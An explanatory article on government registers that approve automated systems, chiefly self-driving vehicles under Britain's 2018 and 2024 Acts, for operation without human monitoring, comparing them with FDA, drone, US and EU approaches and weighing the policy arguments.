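# Government registers of AI systems approved to operate without human monitoring

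## What an approval register is and which ones exist

An approval register is a public list in which a government body names specific automated systems that it has approved for stated uses. Some registers cover unmonitored operation, meaning that no person is watching the system, ready to step in at once, though someone may still audit its work later or help it remotely when it gets stuck. Britain legislated for such a list early. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 required the Secretary of State for Transport to publish a list of all motor vehicles that, in the minister's opinion, can safely drive themselves in at least some circumstances. Its successor, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, requires a public register of authorisations. By mid-2026, no vehicle had ever been listed under the 2018 Act, and the register required by the 2024 Act did not yet exist.

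### The British list and the register that will replace it

The duty to keep the list came into force on 21 April 2021. A year later the government published a web page for it, *Self-driving vehicles listed for use in Great Britain* (2022), with a notice that no vehicles were listed. The notice was still there in May 2026, and the page's update log showed only the original publication date. *Automated vehicles* (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026), a law firm's briefing of 19 June, also reported that the list had no vehicles on it. The 2018 Act gave the minister two years from the list's first publication to report to Parliament on how well it was working. The web page says the minister "will publish" a list, so the two-year period has arguably never started.

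The 2024 Act replaces listing with authorisation. The minister may authorise a single vehicle, or every vehicle of a described type, if it can travel safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. Each authorisation needs a company that answers to the regulator for the vehicle, which the Act calls the "authorised self-driving entity", and the register must record the company's name. The Act also allows a second public register, for operators who oversee journeys that need no one in charge inside the vehicle.

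Ministers have been bringing the Act into force in stages. On 1 January 2026, two sections extended older rules on tampering and vehicle parts to cover software (Digital Policy Alert, *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force*, 2026). Permits for automated passenger services followed on 15 May, according to *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026), a summary by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. But the official text of June 2026 still labelled Part 1, which contains the register, "prospective", meaning not yet in force. The schedule to the Act that abolishes the 2018 list is not yet in force either, so that list remains the law for now.

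Even after Part 1 starts, the minister cannot authorise any vehicle under the Act until a statement of safety principles has taken effect, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the first statement. Lightwood (2026) told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the government would lay the statement in 2027, so the register cannot have its first entry before 2027.

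The government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* aims to have the whole Act working in 2027. *Automated vehicles* (2025), a consultation paper from the Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles (CCAV), narrowed the target to the second half of that year. This looks tight, because the Department for Transport's consultation on the safety principles, *Automated vehicles* (2026), left the details of the authorisation process to a further consultation. Simmons & Simmons also noted that, by late July 2026, the government had not formally responded to the evidence it had gathered on the wider framework, although it had finished gathering that evidence in March.

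From 7 January 2027, businesses may use words such as "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous" to market a vehicle to its users only if the vehicle is on the 2018 list or has an authorisation under the 2024 Act. If the list is still empty on that date, no car maker will be able to market a car to British drivers as "self-driving". CCAV cites a 2022 survey of 2,000 UK car owners by Thatcham Research, an automotive research centre, in which 52% believed they could already buy a self-driving car.

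Robotaxis have not filled the gap. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London on 3 September 2026, but every car has a licensed driver in the driver's seat. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, attributes this to the legal route the companies chose. Transport for London licensed the cars as private hire vehicles, which must have a human driver who stays ready to intervene and remains legally responsible. The new passenger permits allow driverless trials, but no operator in London had finished the first stage of applying for one. A month later, the London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported that no fully autonomous passenger service had yet launched in Europe. A passenger permit would in any case be separate from the register. It lets a company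 run a service in a particular area, with the local transport authority's consent, and can cover a trial of a vehicle that has no authorisation.

### Registered, approved for sale, approved to run unmonitored

People often confuse registering an AI system, approving it for sale and approving it for unmonitored operation. Registration officially records that the system exists and who is responsible for it. Approval for sale means that a regulator accepts the product as fit for the market. Approval for unmonitored operation means that a regulator accepts that nobody needs to watch the system, at least under stated operating conditions (the places, tasks, users and circumstances that the approval covers).

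In Britain, all three can apply to a single car. The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency (DVLA) registers the car and issues its number plate, and type approval lets the maker sell the model. Neither step allows the driver to stop watching the road, which is what the 2018 list covers. The list gives only a model or variant, and officials would use it to decide whether to mark an individual car as self-driving in the DVLA's database.

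The difference between approval for sale and approval to run unmonitored is clearest for automated lane keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate on motorways for long stretches without any command from the driver. A foreign approval can allow a car with such a system to be sold in Britain, but the British government decides whether the driver may stop watching the road. United Nations Regulation 157 sets the requirements for these systems. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that a car approved under that rule, and designed for use in places that include the United Kingdom, "should" qualify for the British list. The agency, which handles vehicle approvals in Britain, still reviews each case for evidence that the car can follow British traffic rules and that the maker has validated the system in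 Britain. It also asks how investigators can download the car's record of automated driving, and how long the car keeps that record. If the maker wants to add the feature to cars already on the road through a software update, it must explain how it will get the keeper's consent and tell the keeper to update the registration record and inform the insurer. The agency says its review does not affect Britain's treaty obligations to recognise other countries' type approvals.

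Registration is also separate from approval in other fields. Makers of medical devices must register their factories and list their products with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but US rules forbid them to present that registration as a sign of approval. Drone operators in Britain and the European Union register with their national aviation authority, which gives them an identification number but does not authorize risky flights.

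### Binding registers and information lists

In a binding register, an approval takes legal effect only when the regulator enters it. The register in the 2024 Act is binding, because an authorisation "takes effect when it is entered in the register". A vehicle missing from it is not authorised, even if its maker holds a letter approving it. An information list reports approvals that took effect elsewhere, so an omission may mislead readers but does not affect the company's approval.

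The British register could briefly show an approval that no longer holds. A suspension or withdrawal takes effect when the minister issues a notice to the responsible entity, or at a later time set in the notice, and the minister must then amend the register "as soon as possible". Anyone who relied on the register to check whether a vehicle may drive itself, such as a police officer or a fleet manager, would need to know how quickly officials update it.

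The 2018 list is harder to classify, but it is best described as a binding register with a narrow effect. Only a vehicle on the list counts as an "automated vehicle" under the 2018 Act, and that status triggers the Act's special rules on insurers' liability. Allchorne and colleagues write that a vehicle could operate legally on British roads only once listed. But under the Act, the minister lists vehicles that "may lawfully be used when driving themselves", so the permission has to come from somewhere else before a vehicle is listed.

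### Three approval traditions

A register records approval decisions. Regulators had procedures for making such decisions long before they dealt with AI, and cars, medical devices and drones each have their own procedures.

Type approval is official confirmation that a product design meets set requirements, and covers every unit built to that design. A car maker applies to a national approval authority. Engineers test sample vehicles and examine the documents, the authority checks that the factory can keep producing vehicles that match, and the maker then issues a certificate of conformity with each car. Under a 1958 UN agreement, countries that apply the same UN regulation accept one another's approvals. The method works well for brakes and lamps, where a test on one sample is good evidence about the rest. Driving software is harder to approve this way because no set of track tests can cover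 everything that happens on a road. A new UN regulation on automated driving systems therefore covers the maker as well as the car. It requires a safety management system, an evaluation of the maker's test methods, and a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is free from unreasonable risk. According to the British consultation in June 2026, the regulation was expected to come into force in early 2027, if adopted.

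The FDA reviews medical devices by three main routes, and the evidence it requires depends on the device's risk and novelty. Most devices that need review take the 510(k) route, in which the maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. This route often requires no clinical trial. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk has no equivalent on the market, so its maker files a De Novo request. If the FDA grants it, the agency creates a new device category with its own controls, and later makers can use that first device as their comparison in a 510(k). The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the maker must supply scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that the device itself is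 reasonably safe and effective. The FDA "clears" the first group, "grants" the second and "approves" the third, but "device clearance" is a convenient name for all three. Each decision covers only the device's stated intended use, so software cleared to flag suspicious scans for a radiologist is not cleared to read them alone.

Drone regulators base approval on the planned flight. In the system that the European Union set up in 2019, and that Britain inherited, low-risk flights need no individual permission and the riskiest need certification much like that of crewed aircraft. For flights in between, the operator applies for an operational authorisation, usually using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment. The operator first describes the aircraft, the crew, and the ground and airspace involved. It then scores the risk to people below, using the drone's size and speed and the population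 density, and the risk of meeting another aircraft. The two scores combine into a level from I to VI, which determines the safety objectives the operator has to meet and how strong the proof must be. The authorisation names the operator and sets the limits of the operation, so it doesn't cover another company that buys the same drone. Most of these authorisations also assume a remote pilot, so holding one is not evidence that a drone operates without human monitoring.

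The British scheme for vehicles combines features of more than one of these approaches. An authorisation can cover every vehicle of a type, as type approval does. It must also state where and in what circumstances the vehicle may drive itself, as a drone permission does. The planned operator licence would add a check on the company running the journeys.

### The lists that exist today

Few public lists were designed to show whether a person has to monitor the system. The table compares the British list and register with three American lists that partly serve this purpose.

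| List | Who keeps it | What is listed | Does listing have legal effect? | Does it show that no human monitors the system? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| British list under the 2018 Act | Secretary of State for Transport | Vehicle models or variants (none as of June 2026) | Yes: it triggers the insurance rules and, from January 2027, allows "self-driving" marketing | Yes, in at least some circumstances |
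| British register under the 2024 Act (not yet in force) | Secretary of State for Transport | Authorisations and their responsible entities | Yes: an authorisation starts on entry | Yes, within the authorised operating conditions |
| California's autonomous vehicle permit holders | California Department of Motor Vehicles | Companies, grouped by type of permit | No: the permit itself has the effect | Partly: a driverless permit means no driver in the car, but remote staff may be watching |
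| AI-enabled medical devices | FDA | AI devices that the FDA has allowed onto the market | No: the individual clearance has the effect | No |
| Utah's AI agreements | Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | Agreements with named companies that relax state rules for a trial | No: the signed agreement has the effect | Only in the text of each agreement |

California's list names companies but not the vehicles, streets and weather that each permit covers. Companies in its "deployment" group may offer their vehicles to the public, but those vehicles may still need a person in the driver's seat. Mercedes-Benz, for example, has been in this group, and its motorway system requires that person to take over on request.

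The FDA's list is much longer, with more than a thousand devices, and the agency warns that it is not complete. It gives the product, company, date and submission number for each device, but has no column for how much a clinician has to do. In 2018 the FDA granted a De Novo request for IDx-DR, software that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the image. The list includes it alongside programs that only mark up scans for a radiologist. A reader has to check the intended use in the FDA's documents on each device to tell them apart.

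Other countries have approved cars whose drivers may stop watching the road in limited conditions, provided they take over when asked. Japan's transport ministry approved a Honda traffic-jam system in November 2020, Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority approved one from Mercedes-Benz in December 2021, and China's industry ministry approved its first two such models in December 2025. These approvals were for individual products, and it is unconfirmed whether any of the three countries also publishes a dedicated list of systems that may run unmonitored.

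## Deciding whether to have a register

A register is one way to regulate AI systems that run without human monitoring. Britain has chosen a register for self-driving cars, while the United States lets car makers certify their own vehicles. The European Union has chosen a public database that lists many AI systems without approving them.

### The case for a register

The reasoning behind the British register comes from *Automated Vehicles: Joint Report* (2022), by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, independent bodies that advise on law reform. The Commissions wanted a clear legal distinction between cars that assist their drivers and cars that drive themselves, and they wanted a regulator, rather than its maker, to decide which kind each car was. Once a car counted as self-driving, the person in the driver's seat would no longer be responsible for how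 it drove, and the company behind the system would answer to the regulator instead.

Several people need to know in advance whether a car is authorised to drive itself. If a police officer stops a car on the motorway because the driver was reading, the driver may have done nothing wrong if the car is authorised to drive itself there, but has probably committed an offence otherwise. An insurer needs to know when it sets a premium, since under the 2018 Act it must compensate the victims of a crash that a listed car causes while driving itself. Someone buying the car second-hand needs to know whether the self-driving feature is what the seller says it is. A public register gives all of them the same answer. It does not show whether the car was driving itself at the moment of a crash, so police and insurers would still need the car's own records.

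The Commissions also wanted to settle who was responsible before anything went wrong. If an automated car keeps misjudging roundabouts, the car maker, the software supplier and the fleet operator can each blame the others. The 2024 Act avoids this by requiring every authorisation to have a responsible entity, which must be of good repute, financially sound and able to carry out its duties.

In *AI Model Registries*, McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) make the same argument about the most capable AI models. They compare a registry to company registration, which requires a firm to name someone who can accept legal papers on its behalf, so that other people can sue it. Under their proposal, a developer would register each qualifying model with its national government before releasing it. The entry would include the model's size, training data, computing power, security and test results,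 and the developer would have to confirm or correct it twice a year. Governments could fine developers a percentage of turnover for failing to register. But enforcement would rely mainly on customers, because businesses would be allowed to use only registered models and would have to check that a model is registered before using it.

This proposal supports only part of the case for an approval register. McKernon and colleagues explicitly reject licensing and mandatory standards, so an entry would show that a developer had filed its information, but not that the model was safe to run without human monitoring. They also want the registry to be "pragmatically confidential", which could stop insurers and the public from reading the details.

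Supporters also argue that a register lets regulators police claims of autonomy. A regulator that objects to the word "driverless" in an advertisement only has to check whether the car is listed, rather than prove what it can and cannot do.

### Self-certification and recalls

American car makers do not need federal approval to sell a new model. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards, and each maker certifies that its vehicles meet them. NHTSA then buys some cars and tests them. If a vehicle does not meet a standard or has a safety defect, the maker must tell the owners and fix it free of charge. The duty to fix defects applies even where no standard covers the problem, so it includes defects in driving software.

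This system has advantages. New designs do not wait in a queue, and the regulator can spend its limited staff time on problems that have appeared. The maker cannot defend itself by saying that the government approved the design. Recalls also work better for software than for brakes, because a maker can often send a correction to every car within days.

The weakness is that the standards cover a car's equipment but hardly cover how its software drives. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the brake-pedal requirement for cars that have no manual controls. Crowell & Moring's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that these cars would still have to stop within the existing distances, but the measurement would start when the software sends the command to brake. A car could therefore pass even if its software would detect a pedestrian too late.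 For now, regulators mostly learn about such failures after a crash or a near miss.

Federal officials are trying to close this gap. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the administration was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. In September the US Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy* promised the first safety standards for "automated vehicle competency". Makers would presumably certify their own compliance with these standards too.

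The closest the federal government has come to a register is AV STEP, a programme NHTSA (2025) proposed in the last days of the Biden administration. Companies that volunteered their automated vehicles for federal oversight, with independent safety assessments and public reporting, could have received exemptions from some vehicle standards. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026.

NHTSA withdrew AV STEP because it had wanted to oversee a large share of automated driving, and the comments it received suggested that few companies would join. According to Crowell & Moring, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the main car makers' association, warned that the reporting burden would probably outweigh the benefits for most applicants. The National Safety Council, a safety charity, wanted the programme to be compulsory. Commenters also disagreed about the independent assessors and about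 how much to leave to the states. A company that can already operate without joining a voluntary register gains little by joining. The failure of AV STEP is therefore evidence against voluntary registers, but much weaker evidence against binding ones.

Congress has not settled the matter. In January 2026 two members of the House, Bob Latta and Debbie Dingell, released a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act. *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (Sidley, 2026) describes it as potentially the first federal statute dedicated to the safety of autonomous vehicles. The draft contained rules on safety cases, but Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, told a hearing that manufacturers would not have to submit them routinely to the regulator, Smart Cities Dive reported. The bill would also override state restrictions, according to *Congress moves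 to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (Briceno, 2026). A House subcommittee advanced the bill in February by 12 votes to 11, according to the vote tracker Congress Docket.

The full House Energy and Commerce Committee passed a broader bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, by 48 votes to 1. Consumer Reports welcomed the vote and said the bill addresses misleading claims about automation and would become part of the five-yearly transportation bill. That larger bill was still in dispute on 18 November, when *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill* (Wilson, 2026) reported on campaigns against it.

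### Liability law and operator licences

A government could also leave safety to the courts. Companies usually know more about their systems than officials do, and if they have to pay for the harm they cause, they have a reason to use that knowledge to prevent it. Insurers would charge more for riskier systems, and the government would not spend money reviewing systems that never hurt anyone.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell explained when liability is likely to succeed. It works well when companies understand the risks better than regulators do, and it is often cheaper to run because the legal system acts only when someone is harmed. It works badly when a company cannot afford to pay for all the harm it might cause, or when victims are unlikely to sue. Both problems can arise with unmonitored systems. A start-up with few assets has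 little to lose from a disastrous failure, and a person whom an automated system wrongly turns down for a loan may never find out why. Even where liability works well, it does not help the police officer at the roadside, because a court decides only after the harm has happened.

Licensing the operator is a more direct alternative. A robotaxi's safety depends partly on whether its operator keeps the sensors clean, responds when the car needs remote help, and takes the fleet off the road in fog. A licence also suits software that changes every few weeks, because the regulator can assess how the company tests changes instead of examining every version. Aviation regulators certify both the type of aircraft and the airline.

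The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes a proposed US federal framework that would divide oversight of automated commercial vehicles that cross state lines in the same way. One agency would oversee how companies operate these vehicles, while NHTSA would keep control of vehicle design.

Operator licences work only where a professional operator runs the system. Robotaxi firms and hauliers are few, and inspectors can visit their depots. But a car model with an automated motorway mode may have a hundred thousand private owners, and the state cannot sensibly vet each of them like a fleet operator. Someone has to assess such products themselves.

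### Disclosure without approval

The EU's AI Act of 2024 relies on disclosure for most of the systems it covers. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes it as essentially product safety law. Systems the Act classes as high-risk must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Some are parts of regulated products like medical devices. Others are stand-alone systems for uses such as hiring or detecting exam fraud. For most of these stand-alone systems, the provider assesses its own compliance and then enters the system in an EU database.

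The EU AI Act's *Recital 131* says that the public part of the EU database of high-risk AI systems should be free, searchable and machine-readable. Public authorities that use high-risk systems must also register and name the system they plan to use. But systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section that only the European Commission and market surveillance authorities can see, and those for critical infrastructure are registered only nationally. These restrictions make the database less open in some of the fields that people might most want to check.

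Lawmakers recently argued over how much companies should disclose. Article 6(3) of the Act lets a provider decide that a system meant for a high-risk field is not itself high-risk, for instance because it only does a narrow procedural task. The original Act still required the provider to register such a system. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to remove this duty as part of a package to cut compliance costs.

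The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), kept the duty, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", but shortened the entry. Providers no longer have to summarise why they consider the system not to be high-risk, or list the countries where they sell it. The entry still shows which exemption the provider relies on, and national authorities can ask for the full assessment. The law appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and took effect three days later. It also postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

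Disclosure takes little effort, and it can cover thousands of systems that no regulator has time to examine. It shows officials and researchers which systems are in use without requiring the state to vouch for them. This may be enough for a hiring tool that a recruiter supervises. It is a poor basis for letting a system run unmonitored, because the company has not had to convince any outsider that the system is safe.

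### Decisions that always need a person

Some people object to ever approving AI systems to make certain decisions without human monitoring. They believe a person who faces prison or deportation is entitled to have another human being consider the case, someone who can listen to an unusual explanation and answer for the result. The International Committee of the Red Cross has taken a similar position on weapons since 2021, when it called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. EU data protection law takes a milder approach. It restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person, and where it permits them, it usually guarantees the right to ask for human intervention.

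The disagreement is partly about what the overseer is for. If the overseer is there to catch mistakes, evidence could show that a system does better alone. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. It warned that a nominal overseer can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable, and proposed requiring agencies to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that their form of oversight works. But if the overseer is there because people are owed a human decision, a lower error rate does not answer the objection to removing the overseer. A government that accepts this view can still have a register, as long as the law specifies which uses can never be on it.

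Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design every high-risk system the article covers so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it is malfunctioning, avoid trusting it automatically, override or ignore its output, and stop it safely. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign this job to people with suitable training and authority. The rule is strictest for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, where two qualified people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work.

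Article 14 does not clearly require someone to watch every moment of operation. It says that oversight should be in proportion to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. For example, a clinic using IDx-DR, eye-screening software that works without a clinician, could give its staff an alarm for bad images, a way to switch the software off, and a weekly review of its results. That might well satisfy Article 14, and a register could describe the arrangement openly. A system with no means of human intervention could not comply, and the two-person rule, where it applies, plainly excludes unmonitored biometric identification. Whether Article 14 requires constant monitoring remains an open question because the duty does not yet apply and no court has interpreted it.

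Article 14 does not apply directly to cars. The AI Act leaves the detailed rules for some products, including vehicles and aircraft, to sector-specific law, which must take the Act's requirements into account. The omnibus added machinery to this group. The EU could therefore have a register of unmonitored vehicles without changing Article 14.

### Three objections to approval

People often worry that listing a system gives false assurance, as official approval did for Volkswagen's diesel cars. The cars were approved in Europe and America, but their software recognised the laboratory test and switched the emission controls fully on only during it. In 2015 American regulators announced that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides on the road. Buyers had trusted an approval that reflected little more than the cars' behaviour in the test. An AI system might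 pass its tests and fail in use without any cheating, because conditions in use differ from those in the test.

The usual reply is that a register should state the operating conditions and the date of approval, and that regulators should keep checking listed systems in ordinary use. This reduces the problem but does not remove it, since few drivers will read an entry before using a phone at the wheel. However, Thatcham's survey of British car owners found that people hold mistaken beliefs about self-driving cars even when there is no register.

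A second objection is that approval delays technology that would save lives. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), a RAND Corporation study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, used a model to compare allowing automated cars on the road once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Allowing them earlier saved more lives over 30 years in every scenario tested, in some cases over half a million more, and saved more over 15 years in nearly all of them. The cars started preventing deaths sooner, and experience on the road could help them improve faster.

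The number of deaths caused by delaying automated cars depends on how long the delay lasts, how much the cars would be driven, and how much safer they are than human drivers. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If automated cars drove 5% of the miles and were 10% safer, a one-year delay would lead to roughly 200 more deaths (40,000 × 0.05 × 0.10). If they drove half the miles and were 80% safer, it would lead to roughly 16,000. Kalra and Groves got their largest figures from long delays and widespread use. Their result is a strong argument against demanding near-perfection but a much weaker one against a register, which might add some months of review and could require cars to be only 10% safer.

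Later work has strengthened both sides. In a 2025 paper, Kusano and colleagues, most of them at the robotaxi company Waymo, compared its driverless cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles and found that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries. If other driverless cars can match this, delaying them does more harm than it seemed to in 2017. But Waymo achieved that record partly in California, which grants permits in stages, so a staged system did not prevent it.

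In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024), Philip Koopman and William Widen argue that a lower total of deaths is not enough. A fleet could save drivers while killing more pedestrians, or drive in ways that would count as negligent in a human. Early failures could also set the technology back. In October 2023 a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business a year later. A model that assumes steady growth after early release would not account for this kind of reversal.

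The third objection is that approval favours large firms, because much of the cost is fixed. If the evidence for an application costs £1 million, that is £1 per car for a company that sells a million cars and £1,000 per car for one that sells a thousand. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are already too demanding and that the omnibus did little except delay them. The omnibus does, however, let smaller companies file simplified technical documents, which assessors must accept, and gives them priority access to supervised testing schemes.

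Approval does not always keep small firms out. IDx-DR, for example, came from a small company in Iowa. Large firms' representatives also object to the burden, as the association that represents most of the large car makers did over AV STEP. A regulator can reasonably cut fees and paperwork for small firms, but it should not accept weaker evidence from them, because a start-up's car can injure a pedestrian as badly as a large company's can.

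### When a register is worth its cost

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell examined whether drug-style approval could work for the most advanced AI models. They concluded that simply copying drug approval would work badly, because the product is hard to define when many companies adapt the same model, some possible harms are too uncertain to be given a probability, and risks can spread from one system to another. They did not rule approval out, and suggested that better testing and experience with other kinds of regulation could make it more workable.

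For a register to make sense, the system needs a task that someone can define. An engineer can test "drive on motorways in dry weather", and a police officer can apply it. General-purpose agents are hard to register in large part because their tasks, such as "help with office work", are too vague to test or enforce.

The harm also has to be measurable, and either frequent enough or well enough understood for a regulator to compare the system with people doing the same work now. Crashes and missed diagnoses leave records, but the harm from a slightly biased system for ranking job applicants is harder to see, so its maker could meet any threshold based on complaints.

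There must also be outsiders who need to check whether a system is approved. Self-driving cars on motorways easily meet this condition, because police, insurers, buyers and other road users all depend on their status. A public list would add little for an automated system that sorts stock inside one company's locked warehouse, because its owner and the workplace safety inspector can deal with each other directly.

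The hardest condition to meet may be having a regulator that can test the systems it approves. Europe's experience is discouraging. In May 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies for technical standards on high-risk AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing with an update from October 2026, records that the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. Only one of these standards, on quality management, had come out by October 2026. A regulator in that position could still keep an information list. But if it opened a binding register without the staff or methods to examine applications, it would have to either reject them all or approve whatever companies sent in.

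## Deciding what an entry covers

A government that keeps a register has to decide what each entry covers. An entry for a car could cover that one car, every car of the same design, or only the design's motorway feature. The entry also has to specify where the system may work, what people still do while it works, and which company is responsible for it. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* deals with all of this in sections 1, 3, 4, 6 and 10, so it is a useful model for other fields.

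### The unit approved

An authorisation can cover a single vehicle, which suits a one-off converted shuttle bus, or a type, which suits a mass-produced car. Under section 3, the minister must describe the type so that the safety assessment and the terms of the authorisation apply equally to every vehicle in it. If a maker fits half the cars of one model with a cheaper radar that is worse at detecting pedestrians, those cars need a separate assessment. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* is looser, allowing the list to identify vehicles by type, by details in a registration document, or "in some other way".

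Section 4 of the 2024 Act requires the authorisation to identify each software feature that lets the car pass the "self-driving test". A car might have one feature for motorways and another for parking. Under section 1, a vehicle passes if it has a feature intended to let it travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. The authorisation must also explain how each feature is switched on and off, in a way that makes it possible to tell which one is engaged at any moment. After a crash in a car park, investigators would need to know whether the car was using its parking feature or its motorway feature, which was not approved for use there.

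In their 2022 report, *Automated Vehicles*, the Law Commissions recommended authorising the vehicle and specifying the self-driving features within it, and the Act does this. They rejected approving the driving software alone and letting makers install it in any car, because the people they consulted stressed that such software is safe only if it is safely built into a vehicle. A program that brakes in time in a small car may stop too late in a loaded van. The features are specified because calling a whole car "self-driving" is misleading if it can drive itself only on motorways.

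The same reasoning applies outside transport. The accuracy of software used to detect disease in photographs of the eye depends on the camera, so an entry that names only the software would extend approval to cameras it has not been tested with.

### Operating conditions

Under section 1, whether a car passes the self-driving test depends on the place and circumstances of the journey, so the same car can pass on a motorway and fail in a village. The authorisation must specify the places and circumstances for each feature, and the places can include sites that are not roads, such as a private depot.

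The Act does not specify how precise the description must be. "Good weather" would be too vague. A limit the car measures, such as detecting lane markings 100 metres ahead, is much easier to test, but a driver or police officer cannot check it from the roadside. An entry probably needs both a technical limit for engineers and a plain version for everyone else, such as "motorways, up to 70 mph, not in fog or snow". It should also state what the car does when it reaches the limit.

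### What "unmonitored" means in law

For each feature, the authorisation must state whether the vehicle has a "user-in-charge". This is a person in the vehicle who can do other things while the feature drives, but may have to take over when the vehicle issues a "transition demand". The demand must give the person enough time to take control, and the vehicle must deal safely with a person who does not respond. If there is no user-in-charge, anyone in the vehicle is only a passenger, and the Act provides for a licensed operator to oversee the journey.

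Both modes count as unmonitored, but the two British Acts define this differently. Under the 2018 Act, a vehicle is driving itself if no individual is controlling it and it "does not need to be monitored". The Act does not define "monitored". Under section 1 of the 2024 Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. The 2024 test therefore depends on whether anyone is monitoring the vehicle, rather than whether it needs monitoring, and counts only watching by someone who means to step in at once.

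Suppose a robotaxi company has staff watch every trip on live video, ready to stop the car, although the car is safe without them. The car is driving itself under the 2018 definition, because it does not need the staff, but it is not travelling autonomously under the 2024 definition while they are watching. The minister could still authorise it, because the self-driving test concerns what the car can do. A car that does need the staff would not qualify under either Act.

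The 2018 wording left doubt about cars that need a person ready to take over. HSF Kramer's *Green light for new Automated and Electric Vehicles Act* (2018), a law firm's briefing, concluded that the definition clearly covered Levels 4 and 5 on the engineering body SAE International's scale of driving automation, but that its coverage of Level 3 was arguably unclear. At Level 3 the car does all the driving, but a person must respond to its requests to take over and is also expected to notice obvious failures, such as a burst tyre.

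The Law Commissions distinguished monitoring from being "receptive" to an alert. They borrowed an example from SAE, in which someone who becomes aware of a ringing telephone has not necessarily been monitoring it. A car may therefore rely on its user to answer a clear and timely demand, but it should not qualify if it relies on the user to notice a burst tyre or an ambulance without being alerted. German law, however, expects drivers to take over in "obvious circumstances", and French law expects them to make way for emergency vehicles. The Commissions worried that companies could use duties like these to blame users for the system's own failures.

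There was more disagreement about remote staff. The Commissions had first proposed that a vehicle could count as self-driving while someone watched it on a screen, as long as that person did not steer or brake. A significant minority of respondents found this counter-intuitive, since the same watching from inside the car would disqualify it. The Commissions changed their minds and recommended the same test whether the person is in the vehicle or watching remotely.

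The table applies the two definitions to common arrangements. The results are interpretations of the wording, because no vehicle has yet been listed or authorised and so no court has had a case to consider.

| Arrangement | 2018 Act: "does not need to be monitored" | 2024 Act: not monitored "with a view to immediate intervention" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Someone steers or brakes remotely | Not driving itself, because a person is controlling it | Not autonomous, for the same reason |
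| Someone watches live video, ready to stop the vehicle | Depends on whether the vehicle needs the watcher | Not autonomous during that trip, but the vehicle can qualify if it is safe without the watcher |
| A remote assistant answers the vehicle's questions, for example about a blocked lane | Probably driving itself, if it detects hazards without help | Autonomous, unless the assistant also watches for hazards in order to step in |
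| On-call staff respond to alarms | Driving itself, if it stays safe until they respond | Autonomous, but it qualifies only if it stays safe until they respond |
| Staff review recordings later | Driving itself, because the journey needed no watcher | Autonomous, because nobody can intervene in a finished journey |

Remote assistance is the hardest case. An assistant might look through the car's cameras and confirm that the car can mount the pavement to let a fire engine pass. If the car then checks for pedestrians itself, the assistant has only given advice. But if the assistant keeps watching in case a child steps out, that part of the journey is monitored under the 2024 definition. Operators will have to be careful about this distinction, because under the Act they are meant to have general responsibility for detecting problems during a journey. They could meet that responsibility with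 alarms and on-call staff, without anyone watching the road.

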